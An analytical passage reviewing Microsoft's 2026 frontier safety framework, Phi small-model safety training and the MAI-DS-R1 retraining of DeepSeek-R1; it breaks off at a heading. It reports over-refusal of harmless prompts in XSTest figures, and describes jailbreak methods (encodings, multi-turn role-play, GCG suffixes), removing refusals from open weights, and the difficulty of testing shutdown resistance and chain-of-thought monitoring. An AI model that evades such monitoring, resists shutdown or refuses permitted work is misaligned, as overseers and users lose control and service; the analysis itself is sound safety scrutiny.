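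Microsoft has many outside testers available. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts ten firms with general red-teaming expertise that the company worked with over the year, and eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft also has formal agreements with two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, these agreements cover tests before deployment and research into better testing methods.

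All of this lets readers hold Microsoft to a higher standard, but it doesn't show that an outsider tested a particular model. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said in a statement quoted by ITPro that testing for national security risks has to involve governments, because it depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with. By that reasoning, a purely internal assessment of weapons risk would be incomplete.

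#### Comparison with what is already available

Evaluators may also consider factors beyond the test results in what Microsoft calls a holistic risk assessment. One factor is how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and information, including open-weight models.

There is a good case for the comparison, because withholding Microsoft's model prevents very little if an attacker can already get the same help from a free one. But the baseline rises as other developers release similar models. A model that adds a lot to what an attacker can do this year may add almost nothing next year, and its rating could fall even though it is just as dangerous. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

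The same assessment covers "potential system-level mitigations", meaning safeguards in the product around the model, such as filters. In the next step, Microsoft gives the model a "pre-mitigation" score. If evaluators count safeguards that Microsoft expects to add later, the score is no longer fully pre-mitigation, and a model that belongs at high could start at medium. Microsoft doesn't explain how it keeps these safeguards out of the score. The wider assessment also sounds more optional in the 2026 version, because its results "may also inform" the rating, whereas in the 2025 version they informed it.

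### The thresholds for each risk level

The deeper assessment ends with a rating for each tracked capability. The table below paraphrases the thresholds, which Microsoft left unchanged in the 2026 version. An "expert" in the weapons column has PhD-level education in a related field, and a "medium-skilled" person has, for example, a degree-level background in science or engineering. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about.

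| Risk level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information; can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help in developing a known threat | Helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing, spoofing or social engineering by partly automating target-finding and planning, but not execution | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs people to step in when complex errors occur or conditions change |
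| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled person meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains or developing complex malware | Completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
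| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding it up |

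The line between medium and high matters most because a model rated high needs extra safeguards before release. In the weapons column, the rating depends heavily on who the model helps. Under a literal reading, a model that saves a trained biologist a great deal of work on a known pathogen is still only medium, because help to an expert counts as high only if the expert is working on something novel.

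The cyber column leaves a gap between medium and high, and its high and critical levels overlap. A model that helped a low-skilled person carry out an ordinary, moderately damaging attack would exceed the medium description, which excludes execution, but fall short of the "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks in the high one. A zero-day in widely used software is presumably also a "major vulnerability", so a model that helped a low-skilled person find and exploit one could fit either high or critical.

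Microsoft also defines its cyber thresholds almost entirely by how much a model helps a human attacker. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers were converging on two warning signs, a model that greatly helps non-experts and a model that can run an attack from start to finish by itself. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, explicitly cover automated attacks. Microsoft's evaluators would have to count an attack the model runs by itself as a very large amount of help to whoever started it, or use the autonomy column, which doesn't mention attacks.

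"Meaningful" has no definition either. The Forum concedes that such words leave developers to use their own judgement and make companies' ratings hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent rating of published frameworks, found the same weakness across the industry, with every provider scoring below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because evaluation methods are still immature and it needs flexibility across different models. Those reasons are fair, but two careful evaluators could read the same results and disagree about whether Microsoft may deploy the model.

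The autonomy column is more concrete because it measures tasks in hours and days of human work, but Microsoft doesn't say how often a model has to succeed at them. A model might complete hour-long tasks nearly always and day-long tasks half the time, so its level would depend on the success rate required.

### Loss of control and harmful manipulation

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of tracked capabilities in 2026, but it set no thresholds for them. It says this is because it is still researching how to evaluate models for these risks before deployment and what level of risk it should accept. It adds that manipulation risk often comes from a particular product or conversation, and that it prohibits customers from using its AI services to intentionally manipulate or misinform people.

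Evaluators can give a model a locked practice system and see whether it breaks in. It is much harder to test whether a model would resist shutdown once deployed, especially if it can tell that it is being tested. Other developers are struggling with this too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, safeguards against loss of control remain "vastly underdeveloped", and providers typically describe open research directions instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on manipulation and misalignment during 2025, so Microsoft was joining a trend.

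Still, the missing thresholds make the procedure incomplete. Microsoft says it rates a model from low to critical on its tracked capabilities, and to justify release, it has to show that it has brought the risk down to low or medium. Without defined levels for a capability, evaluators could report what they tested and found, but they couldn't say whether the risk was low enough for release.

Microsoft AI has since drafted rules on the same subjects in its Humanist AI Code of Conduct. It released the first draft for public consultation in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Under the draft, MAI models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, must stay within their authorised scope and must not assist with harmful manipulation at scale. Microsoft AI expects the finished code to guide development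 from 2027 and says it hasn't trained its current models on the code. Evaluators could eventually test models against it, but Microsoft would still have to decide how much misbehaviour makes a model high risk.

### Security and safeguards

Microsoft gives every model that triggers the first screen a baseline level of security and raises it according to the pre-mitigation score. Using that score makes sense because someone who steals the weights can remove refusals and won't be running Microsoft's filters, so security has to match what the model can do without safeguards. A model that scores high before mitigation should keep its stronger protection even after safeguards have brought the product down to medium.

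For a model rated high risk, Microsoft aims to keep out most cybercrime groups and malicious insiders. Its example measures include encrypting the weights, using several layers of defence, limiting access mainly to core research, safety and security teams, and hiring or assigning people to try to steal the weights. It doesn't claim that these measures would stop a state-backed group.

At the critical level, Microsoft promises the "highest level" of security but concedes that reaching it will take further work and investment. Likely requirements include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Because model weights are large, a bandwidth limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. If each of MAI-Thinking-1's 962 billion parameters took up one byte, copying them at one megabyte per second would take about 11 days.

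Microsoft gives four examples of safeguards for bringing a high or critical model down to low or medium:

- training the model to refuse harmful requests
- giving customers documentation on the model's abilities, limits and prohibited uses
- monitoring for abuse and responding to incidents
- releasing the model first to a small group of trusted users

Evaluators then test again, and if the rating is still too high, Microsoft adds more safeguards. The name of this step includes the phrase "safety buffer", but Microsoft doesn't describe one. With a buffer, a developer would normally act when results come close to a threshold, before the model crosses it. Frameworks differ on such buffers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

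Most of these safeguards depend on Microsoft controlling how people use the model. If Microsoft released the weights openly, users could train away the refusals and run the model where nobody monitors it. The framework has no separate rule for open weights, but its access limits at the high risk level are hard to reconcile with a public download. On a natural reading, Microsoft shouldn't openly release a model that scores high before mitigation.

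### Pausing and approving

Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until its methods are good enough. The wording is the same in both versions of the framework, and Microsoft repeated the promise in its report to the G7 scheme.

The clause is strong because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception if competitors carry on. It also refers to any risk Microsoft identifies under the framework, not just those rated high or critical, so it could apply to loss of control even without thresholds.

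Its weakness is that Microsoft alone decides whether a risk is beyond its ability to mitigate. The company doesn't specify who makes that decision, whether it would stop work on related models or whether it would tell the public. Outsiders couldn't easily tell a safety pause from an ordinary delay. Some other frameworks go further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions commitments to delete a model's weights as well as to pause.

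For the final decision, Microsoft gives the results before and after mitigation to the Executive Officers responsible for its AI governance program, or to their delegates. They also receive a recommendation, which has to argue that:

1. the safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk
2. the model's marginal benefits outweigh the risk that remains
3. the safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment

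The officers or delegates accept or reject the recommendation. They must also judge whether the staff behind it tried in good faith to find the limits of the model's abilities, which gives them grounds to send back a weak evaluation even if its results look reassuring.

Microsoft doesn't name the officers. They are most likely Brad Smith, its president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, who jointly lead the company's Responsible AI Council, according to the transparency report. The more important gap is that the officers can use delegates. Microsoft sets no minimum seniority for a delegate who approves a release and doesn't require the delegate to be independent of the development team, although it does require that independence when staff decide whether to bring in outside testers. Internal audit and board oversight apply to the framework as a whole, and employees can report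 concerns anonymously.

### What else changed in 2026

Apart from the scope and the two new capabilities, these are the main differences between the versions:

| Matter | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | Three points in development | Four points, with a new one after post-training |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risk profile changes materially |
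| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days of adoption, for material revisions |
| Monitoring of chain-of-thought | One of the possible safeguards | No mention |
| Serious incidents | Channels for reporting them, and fixes | Also investigations, after-action reviews and, as appropriate, reports to regulators and affected customers |

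Under the new rule, Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment after a material change to the model. Its examples are significant fine-tuning and giving people the ability to fine-tune the model. An assessment at that point is more useful than one that falls due five months later. But a model can become more dangerous without changing, because attackers find better prompts or build better tools around it. The old rule, which required a new assessment every six months, would have caught that. Now Microsoft must rely on the six-monthly screen, which uses general benchmarks, or on someone at the company noticing.

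Chain-of-thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Automated monitoring of that text can reveal a harmful plan that doesn't appear in the answer. Oddly, Microsoft removed its commitment to this monitoring in the same revision that added loss of control, the risk for which the monitoring seems most useful. Microsoft may still do this monitoring, which the 2025 version promised only "as appropriate", but the framework no longer commits it to doing so.

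Microsoft's change log lists "adjusting the cadence" of the deeper assessment but omits that the fixed schedule is gone. It also omits the removal of chain-of-thought monitoring. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that change logs need to give reasons, because otherwise outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Microsoft's log gives short reasons for some entries, such as "emerging industry standards".

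The 2026 changes loosened the published commitment, though Microsoft says in its transparency report that they "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Its teams may still repeat the deeper assessment every six months, or they may never have done so. Microsoft may also not count a change of schedule as operational policy.

### What the public should find

Microsoft sets no deadline and names no place for the information it promises to publish about a model's capabilities and limits, relevant evaluations and risk classification. For an in-scope model, a reader should look for these items:

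- **Scope statement:** whether Microsoft treated the model as in scope, and under which law or fine-tuning rule. Microsoft doesn't expressly promise this, but without it a reader can't interpret gaps in the other items.
- **Screening result:** whether the model showed frontier capabilities, preferably with the names of the benchmarks and the scores. This arguably falls under "relevant evaluations", although Microsoft doesn't mention the screen there by name.
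- **Risk level for each capability:** low, medium, high or critical for weapons, cyberoperations and autonomy. Microsoft promises to publish the classification but doesn't specify whether it will give the level before safeguards, after them or both. For loss of control and manipulation, the most a reader can expect is an account of the testing.
- **Evaluation summary:** what the evaluators tested, how they elicited the model's abilities and what they found. Microsoft says its documentation for customers will include a summary of the results.
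- **Outside testers:** who they were, and whether they ran their own tests or reviewed Microsoft's. Microsoft promises to disclose the extent of their involvement "where applicable".
- **Mitigations:** the safety and security measures Microsoft applied, which the same documentation should summarise.

If the screen finds no frontier capabilities, the procedure stops, and only the scope statement and the screening result are relevant. The framework requires none of the six items for a model that is out of scope. A missing risk level is therefore evidence that Microsoft broke a promise only if the model was in scope and went on to the deeper assessment.

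## The Phi family of small models

Microsoft's framework doesn't name Phi, and the family is far below the compute thresholds in the 2026 version. Phi-4's estimated training compute is about 8% of the EU threshold. Microsoft also says it wants to avoid applying the framework's requirements to models built for speed and efficiency, which describes Phi well. The Responsible AI program still covers Phi and has its own check before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central oversight process that verifies whether teams have dealt with a release's risks.

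*Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has reorganised the program's internal standard around models, platform services and applications. The model layer matters most for Phi, because people who download one of its open models don't get the filters and monitoring in Microsoft's own services.

### How Phi models learn from larger ones

The Phi teams' central idea is that better training data can make up for a smaller model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, explain how they applied it to a model with 14 billion parameters:

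1. They collected "seeds", which are passages from web pages, books and code that score well for educational value and depth of reasoning.
2. They had language models rewrite the seeds as exercises, discussions and worked solutions.
3. They had a model criticise and improve the drafts, and ran tests on the code.
4. They mixed the results with filtered web text and other human-written material, and pre-trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens.

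The team built 50 broad types of synthetic dataset this way, totaling about 400 billion tokens. It also filtered questions collected from websites and forums. A model answered each question several times, and the team dropped questions whose answers all agreed, since they were probably too easy, and those whose answers were entirely inconsistent, since they were probably too hard or ambiguous.

Training a small model on the output of a larger one, its teacher, is called distillation. Abdin and colleagues write that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, but that Phi-4 did more than distill its teacher, GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against GPT-4o's 50.6%, and 80.4% against 74.6% on competition mathematics. For its MAI family, Microsoft AI has a policy against distilling other developers' models.

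Some of that ability came from training after the main run. In direct preference optimisation, developers show a model pairs of better and worse answers and adjust it towards the better ones. Abdin and colleagues aimed one round of this at the single tokens that decide whether a solution succeeds. They sampled many continuations from different points in a solution, estimated the chance of a correct answer from each point, and looked for tokens $t_i$ where that chance changed sharply:

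$$\left| p(\text{success} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_i) - p(\text{success} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}) \right| \geq p_{\text{gap}}$$

Microsoft then trained Phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the chance of a correct answer over tokens that lowered it. Its score on GPQA, a test of science reasoning, rose from 47.3% before preference training to 53.6% after this round and 56.1% after a more conventional one. Preference training therefore raised the score by nearly nine points, though it adds very little to a model's total compute.

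The newest general model in the family is Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which handles images as well as text. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, describe training it on 200 billion tokens. They started from Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft had made by training Phi-4 on an additional 16 billion tokens. Where a public dataset had good questions but wrong answers, the team had larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, write new answers.

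Microsoft published this model a month after the 2026 version of the framework, so the one-third rule for fine-tuned models applied to it. The model is nearly the same size as Phi-4, and its two rounds of extra training together used about 2% as many tokens as Phi-4's pre-training, far below one third.

### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft described its safety method for Phi most fully in 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call it a "break-fix" cycle, because one team repeatedly tries to break the model and another trains it to fix what the first team found. Each round has five stages:

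1. **Data curation.** The developers gather examples of harmful requests and suitable replies. They take some from public datasets, often with replies rewritten by GPT-4, and write others to address earlier failures.
2. **Safety training.** They mix these examples into the model's ordinary fine-tuning and preference training.
3. **Measurement.** They run safety and quality benchmarks on several candidate models and choose which to pass on.
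4. **Red teaming.** Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the candidates.
5. **Finding weaknesses.** The developers use the benchmark and red-team results to decide what the next round of data should cover.

The red team modelled two kinds of attacker, each in single prompts and in longer conversations:

| Attacker | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly for harmful content | GPT-4 plays the attacker over five or eight turns |
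| Intermediate | Disguises the request with simple encodings or uses publicly known jailbreaks | Gets the model to agree to a series of prompts, or escalates gradually from harmless questions |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The team looked for hate speech, sexual and violent content, bias, problems with current events, and help with phishing and cybersecurity. It automated much of the work with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming software, and checked the automated scores by hand. It also ran the same tests on rival open models.

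Haider and colleagues measured the effect by running a set of the red team's prompts on Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of the cycle. The amount of harmful content fell by 75% on average. The researchers warn that the percentages of harmful content are higher than in ordinary use, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. The 75% drop may overstate how much the models would improve against unfamiliar attacks, because the developers had used the red team's findings to choose their training data.

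XSTest, a public benchmark with 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that only sound dangerous, provides a partial check:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma (7B) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
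| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused almost nothing, so small size alone clearly does not make a model cautious. The safety training also led to refusals of harmless requests, about a quarter of them in Phi-3-small's case. Haider and colleagues write that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium here, which seems to understate the difference. Llama 3 refused a few more of the harmful prompts and wrongly refused 6 harmless ones, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium.

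For Phi-3.5, released in August 2024, the red team had fluent speakers test one model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. However, role-playing over several turns led it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller Phi-3.5-mini refused 88% of malicious prompts in German but only 60% in Japanese.

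### What the documents cover from Phi-4 onwards

Abdin and colleagues kept the main parts of this method for Phi-4: safety data in the later stages of training, automated tests and an exercise by the AI Red Team. In the automated tests, GPT-4o simulated conversations and scored Phi-4's replies for severity. Phi-4 did better than Phi-3-medium on jailbreaks, giving harmful replies in 7.3% of conversations, compared with 11.1%. But when asked to continue harmful content, it gave a reply of at least moderate severity 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Phi-3-medium. Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma also had lower rates than Phi-4. Part of this gap may come from a change in the scoring model, because the scores for Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma are identical to those in the Phi-3 paper, which used GPT-4 to score replies.

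The AI Red Team spent two weeks testing Phi-4, posing as ordinary and hostile users. It found that Phi-4 behaved similarly to Phi-3 and identified several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training. Abdin and colleagues add that red teaming is needed across more scenarios and kinds of harm. They also thank staff from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board and Office of Responsible AI for helping them meet the company's standards, which is decent evidence that the general program applied to Phi-4.

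In early 2025, Microsoft added Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal to the family. Microsoft describes the multimodal model as a single system that handles text, sound and images and is small enough to run on users' own devices. The Decoder's *Microsoft expands its SLM lineup with new multimodal and mini Phi-4 models* reports that both models can be downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Phi-4-reasoning followed in the spring. Each of these models needs its own safety evidence, because the Phi-4 tests can't show how a model behaves after Microsoft has taught it to reason at length or handle sound. *A story of SLM*, a timeline by one of Phi's developers, mentions a later release whose safety method resembled the break-fix cycle, so the approach outlasted Phi-3.

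Aneja and colleagues put safety examples in the last of Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B's three training stages. They drew on public datasets covering hateful memes, harmful requests and safe reasoning under attack. They then ran automated red teaming on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, building on the earlier safety assessment of Phi-4-reasoning. The model failed 1.4% of the text tests and 4.5% of the tests that included an image.

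Those two percentages are hard to use because the report doesn't say how many prompts the tests included or what counted as a failure. It describes both tests as an "automated content safety evaluation measuring safety policies." Readers can tell that the model does worse with images, but not how hard the tests were.

| Model | Harms tested | Testers | Framework or dangerous-capability evaluation |
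|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, April 2024 | Harmful content, bias, phishing and cybersecurity, protected content, jailbreaks | Developers and AI Red Team | Predates the framework; no such evaluation reported |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, August 2024 | Sexual and violent content, hate speech and jailbreaks in four languages | Developers and AI Red Team, with fluent speakers | Predates the framework; no such evaluation reported |
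| Phi-4, December 2024 | Harmful content, protected content, invented information, jailbreaks | Developers and AI Red Team | Predates the framework; no such evaluation reported |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, March 2026 | The same areas as Phi-4, plus harmful or misleading images | Automated tests on Azure; no team named | The safety section mentions neither |

The categories changed little in two years, although the models' abilities changed considerably. Aneja and colleagues trained the vision model to find buttons, menus and text fields on a screen, and recommend it as a basis for agents that operate computers. The tests they list mainly cover what the model writes or how it responds to an image. They list no test of harmful actions, such as deleting files or following instructions planted on a web page, although the work on misleading images may overlap with that.

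None of the tests in the table measures a tracked high-risk capability as the framework defines it. The Phi-3 team asked the model for help with phishing and cybersecurity to check whether it would produce harmful content, but did not measure how much it would help an attacker once its refusals were gone. The Phi-3 paper acknowledges that misuse such as "fraud, spam, or malware production may be possible" and makes developers who build on the model responsible for keeping their applications legal.

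### Is a small model a safe one?

Because Phi's weights are open, anyone can train away its refusals. Developers also retrain Phi models for harmless purposes. For example, Microsoft's Hugging Face page lists MediPhi, a version of Phi for clinical text. Such retraining can accidentally weaken refusals, so Haider and colleagues sensibly tell developers to repeat their safety evaluations after fine-tuning.

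The cost of retraining isn't much of an obstacle. The last training stage of Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which includes the safety data along with long documents and sets of images, used about 12 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that is

$$6 \times (15 \times 10^{9}) \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A server with eight H100 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, would finish in about four days. Someone who only wanted to remove refusals would probably need far less compute, because they could ignore everything else the model learned in that stage. Microsoft also released the fine-tuning code.

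The Phi-3 red team simulated two kinds of attacker, neither of whom retrains the model. The stronger one, called the intermediate attacker, uses encodings, jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, which can all be tried on a chatbot the user can't alter. That limit would be reasonable for a hosted model, but it is strange for Phi-3 because Microsoft gives the model away and anyone who downloads it can retrain it.

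Microsoft's AI Red Team tested Phi-4 with GCG, an algorithm that searches for strings of text that defeat a model's refusals when added to a prompt. The team ran the search on Phi-3-medium and found that the resulting strings didn't work on Phi-4. This suggests that Phi-4 has some resistance to attacks copied from other models. But GCG works best with access to the target model's weights, and an attacker who has downloaded Phi-4 can run it on Phi-4 directly.

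Microsoft can't recall a model after releasing it, so people may keep using an old model after the company publishes a safer one. In July 2026, Microsoft's Hugging Face page showed about 1.27 million downloads for Phi-3.5-vision and 960,000 for Phi-3.5-mini, both from 2024, compared with about 19,000 for Phi-4-reasoning, from 2025. Some of the most downloaded Phi models are therefore older ones with older safety training.

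All this matters only if the model can do something dangerous once its refusals are gone. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0 against 39.4 for GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues had trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowered the score a little, but they also acknowledge that its size limits how many facts it can hold. But Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. Distillation and carefully prepared data seem to have passed on reasoning much more successfully than knowledge.

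Poor factual recall reduces the weapons risk from a model. A model that invents biographies is likely to invent laboratory details too, and a person without training might not notice. This protection is weaker against an attacker who can supply the facts. Abdin and colleagues suggest a search engine as a partial remedy for Phi-4's factual errors, and it would also help a malicious user. The framework's deeper assessment would test a small model that reasons well and can look up facts it doesn't know.

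The training data gives little indication of whether Phi-4 knows anything hazardous. The filters that Abdin and colleagues describe select for quality and reasoning, and the sources include scientific papers from PubMed Central and code from GitHub, both of which are normal training data for a good science and coding model. Without a test for hazardous knowledge, the case that Phi can't help much with a weapon depends on its size and its general benchmark scores.

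### The case for proportionate rules

Microsoft holds that governance should be in proportion to what a model can do, so capability should trigger the stricter procedure, and a model shouldn't get special treatment merely because Microsoft trained it or released its weights. This is also practical because Microsoft releases dozens of small models for everything from clinical notes to power grids, and specialists in biological weapons have limited time.

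When they released Phi-3, Haider and colleagues similarly argued that the models would have no meaningful effect on marginal risk (the risk added to what already existed) because larger models and other open information were available. Their own results support this argument more than they point out. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was already free to download and refused only 4% of harmful prompts on XSTest, so an attacker looking for an unguarded small model had no need to retrain Phi-3. The availability of larger hosted models is weaker support, since their operators can watch for abuse and close accounts.

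The newest Phi model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, also looks less capable than its rivals. It scored 54.3% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, while Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored over 70%. Someone who wanted an open model for harmful purposes would have had more capable options.

So Microsoft is probably right not to put every Phi release through a full assessment. But the 2026 version's scope depends largely on legal categories and compute, and Phi's developers have spent years showing how much ability they can get from little compute. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 outperformed "much larger frontier models" on mathematics contests held after they had collected its training data. They left OpenAI's o1 and similar reasoning models out of the main comparison because those cost much more to run, so Phi-4 probably didn't surpass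 the most capable models of the time. If a later small model did, it could still fall outside the 2026 version's scope.

Closing that gap would take Microsoft very little work, because the Phi teams already run many general benchmarks. For the strongest model in each generation, the company could briefly explain why the scores didn't warrant a deeper assessment. It could also run one dangerous-capability evaluation on the small open model that reasons best, after training out its refusals and giving it a search tool.

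## MAI-DS-R1, a modified DeepSeek model

MAI-DS-R1 is Microsoft AI's modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that was already free to download. Microsoft AI trained it to answer political questions that DeepSeek-R1 had avoided and to refuse harmful requests more often, then released the new weights. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, made MAI-DS-R1 generally available on its own model service on 17 April 2025. The Systems Analysis Wiki dates the release to May, but Microsoft's later paperwork also gives April.

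DeepSeek-R1's avoidance of certain subjects is well documented. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the model's censorship, collected 10,030 prompts likely to trigger it and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them, a much lower rate than R1. Much of R1's censorship therefore probably came from its later training, so it was reasonable to expect that further training could remove it.

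### The training data

In their launch post, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe how Microsoft AI built about 350,000 examples on blocked topics:

1. They collected and filtered keywords.
2. They turned the keywords into multiple questions.
3. They translated the questions into various languages.
4. They generated answers, with the reasoning behind them, using DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's internal models.

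Microsoft added 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. The examples came from three collections, CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which developers use to teach models to decline unsuitable requests and resist jailbreaks.

The fourth step is a little odd, because Microsoft AI used the censored model to help write the uncensored answers. In the *MAI-DS-R1* card in the Azure catalogue, Microsoft attributes the reasoning and answers for both datasets to DeepSeek-R1 and doesn't mention internal models. Microsoft doesn't explain in either place how it kept R1's refusals and slants out of the new training data.

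### The blocked-topic test

Microsoft AI ran all the published tests itself. It compared MAI-DS-R1 with the original DeepSeek model and with R1-1776, a version further trained by the AI search company Perplexity. The first test used about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. An internal Microsoft language model also scored each answer from 0 to 4, following guidelines on relevance.

| Model | Prompts answered | Average score |
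|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.7% | 1.68 |
| R1-1776 | 99.1% | 2.76 |
| MAI-DS-R1 | 99.3% | 3.62 |

Hassan and colleagues think R1-1776 scored lower because it tended to give templated answers, which were factual but sometimes less relevant.

The test is good evidence that MAI-DS-R1 stopped refusing these questions, but much weaker evidence that its answers are accurate or fair, because a fluent, relevant but slanted answer could get full marks. Microsoft AI doesn't say whether it kept the test topics out of the training data. If it used the same keywords to create both the test and the training data, the result is weak evidence of how the model handles sensitive subjects that the developers hadn't thought of. Outsiders can't rerun the scoring without Microsoft's internal judge.

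Microsoft's reported results also need careful reading. It defines the first measure as the share of *previously blocked* prompts that a model answers, yet DeepSeek-R1 answered nearly a third of them. Perhaps R1 refuses on some attempts and answers on others, or perhaps some of the prompts were never blocked. The launch post also claims a "2.2x" improvement over R1 in answering, but MAI-DS-R1's percentage in the table is 3.2 times R1's. The 2.2 seems to be the increase relative to R1 (3.2 minus 1), whereas the "2.1x" claimed for answer quality is the ratio of the two models' scores.

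Microsoft wrote in the summary of its *MAI-DS-R1* card on Hugging Face that the model "blocked 99.3% of samples", the opposite of what the company meant. A later copy of the card hosted by FriendliAI has "unblocked".

### The harm test

Training a model to refuse less in one area could make it refuse less in others. To check for this, Microsoft AI used 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A publicly available classifier, which Microsoft doesn't name, judged whether each response was harmful. Microsoft published the results as rates, so the counts below are whole numbers that match those rates and add up to 320.

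| Category | Prompts | Harmful answers, DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful answers, R1-1776 | Harmful answers, MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 80 | 60 | 63 | 21 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 27 | 26 | 20 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 42 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other harmful content | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
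| **Total** | **320** | **141** | **154** | **67** |

As Microsoft claims, MAI-DS-R1 gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as either of the two models it was compared with. But more than half of the improvement over DeepSeek-R1 came from the copyright category, where a typical harmful answer is the full lyrics of a song. Without that category, harmful answers fell 43%, from 81 to 46, which is still a real improvement but smaller than the overall reduction.

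MAI-DS-R1 improved much less in the cybercrime category than in the chemical and biological one. It still gave a harmful answer to 20 of the 52 cybercrime prompts, seven fewer than the original. With so few prompts, some of that difference could be chance.

Microsoft AI separately ran the classifier on the reasoning that each model writes before its answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can read this reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal. MAI-DS-R1's reasoning was harmful for 43 prompts, compared with 126 for DeepSeek-R1 and 104 for R1-1776. On cybercrime, however, it produced more harmful reasoning than R1-1776, with 16 cases against 11.

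The overall comparison with R1-1776's reasoning is also less certain than it looks. Microsoft recorded 67 parse errors for R1-1776's reasoning and none for MAI-DS-R1's, without explaining how it counted them. If it counted them all as harmful, only 37 of R1-1776's 104 cases would be actual findings of harm, fewer than MAI-DS-R1's 43. The comparison of final answers doesn't have this problem because there were far fewer parse errors.

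The launch post includes examples chosen by Microsoft. In one, both models were asked to write a script for a romance scam. R1-1776 wrote seven scenes, with replies to a suspicious victim's objections, under a disclaimer about educational purposes. MAI-DS-R1 refused and offered advice on recognising scams.

### Reasoning after the retraining

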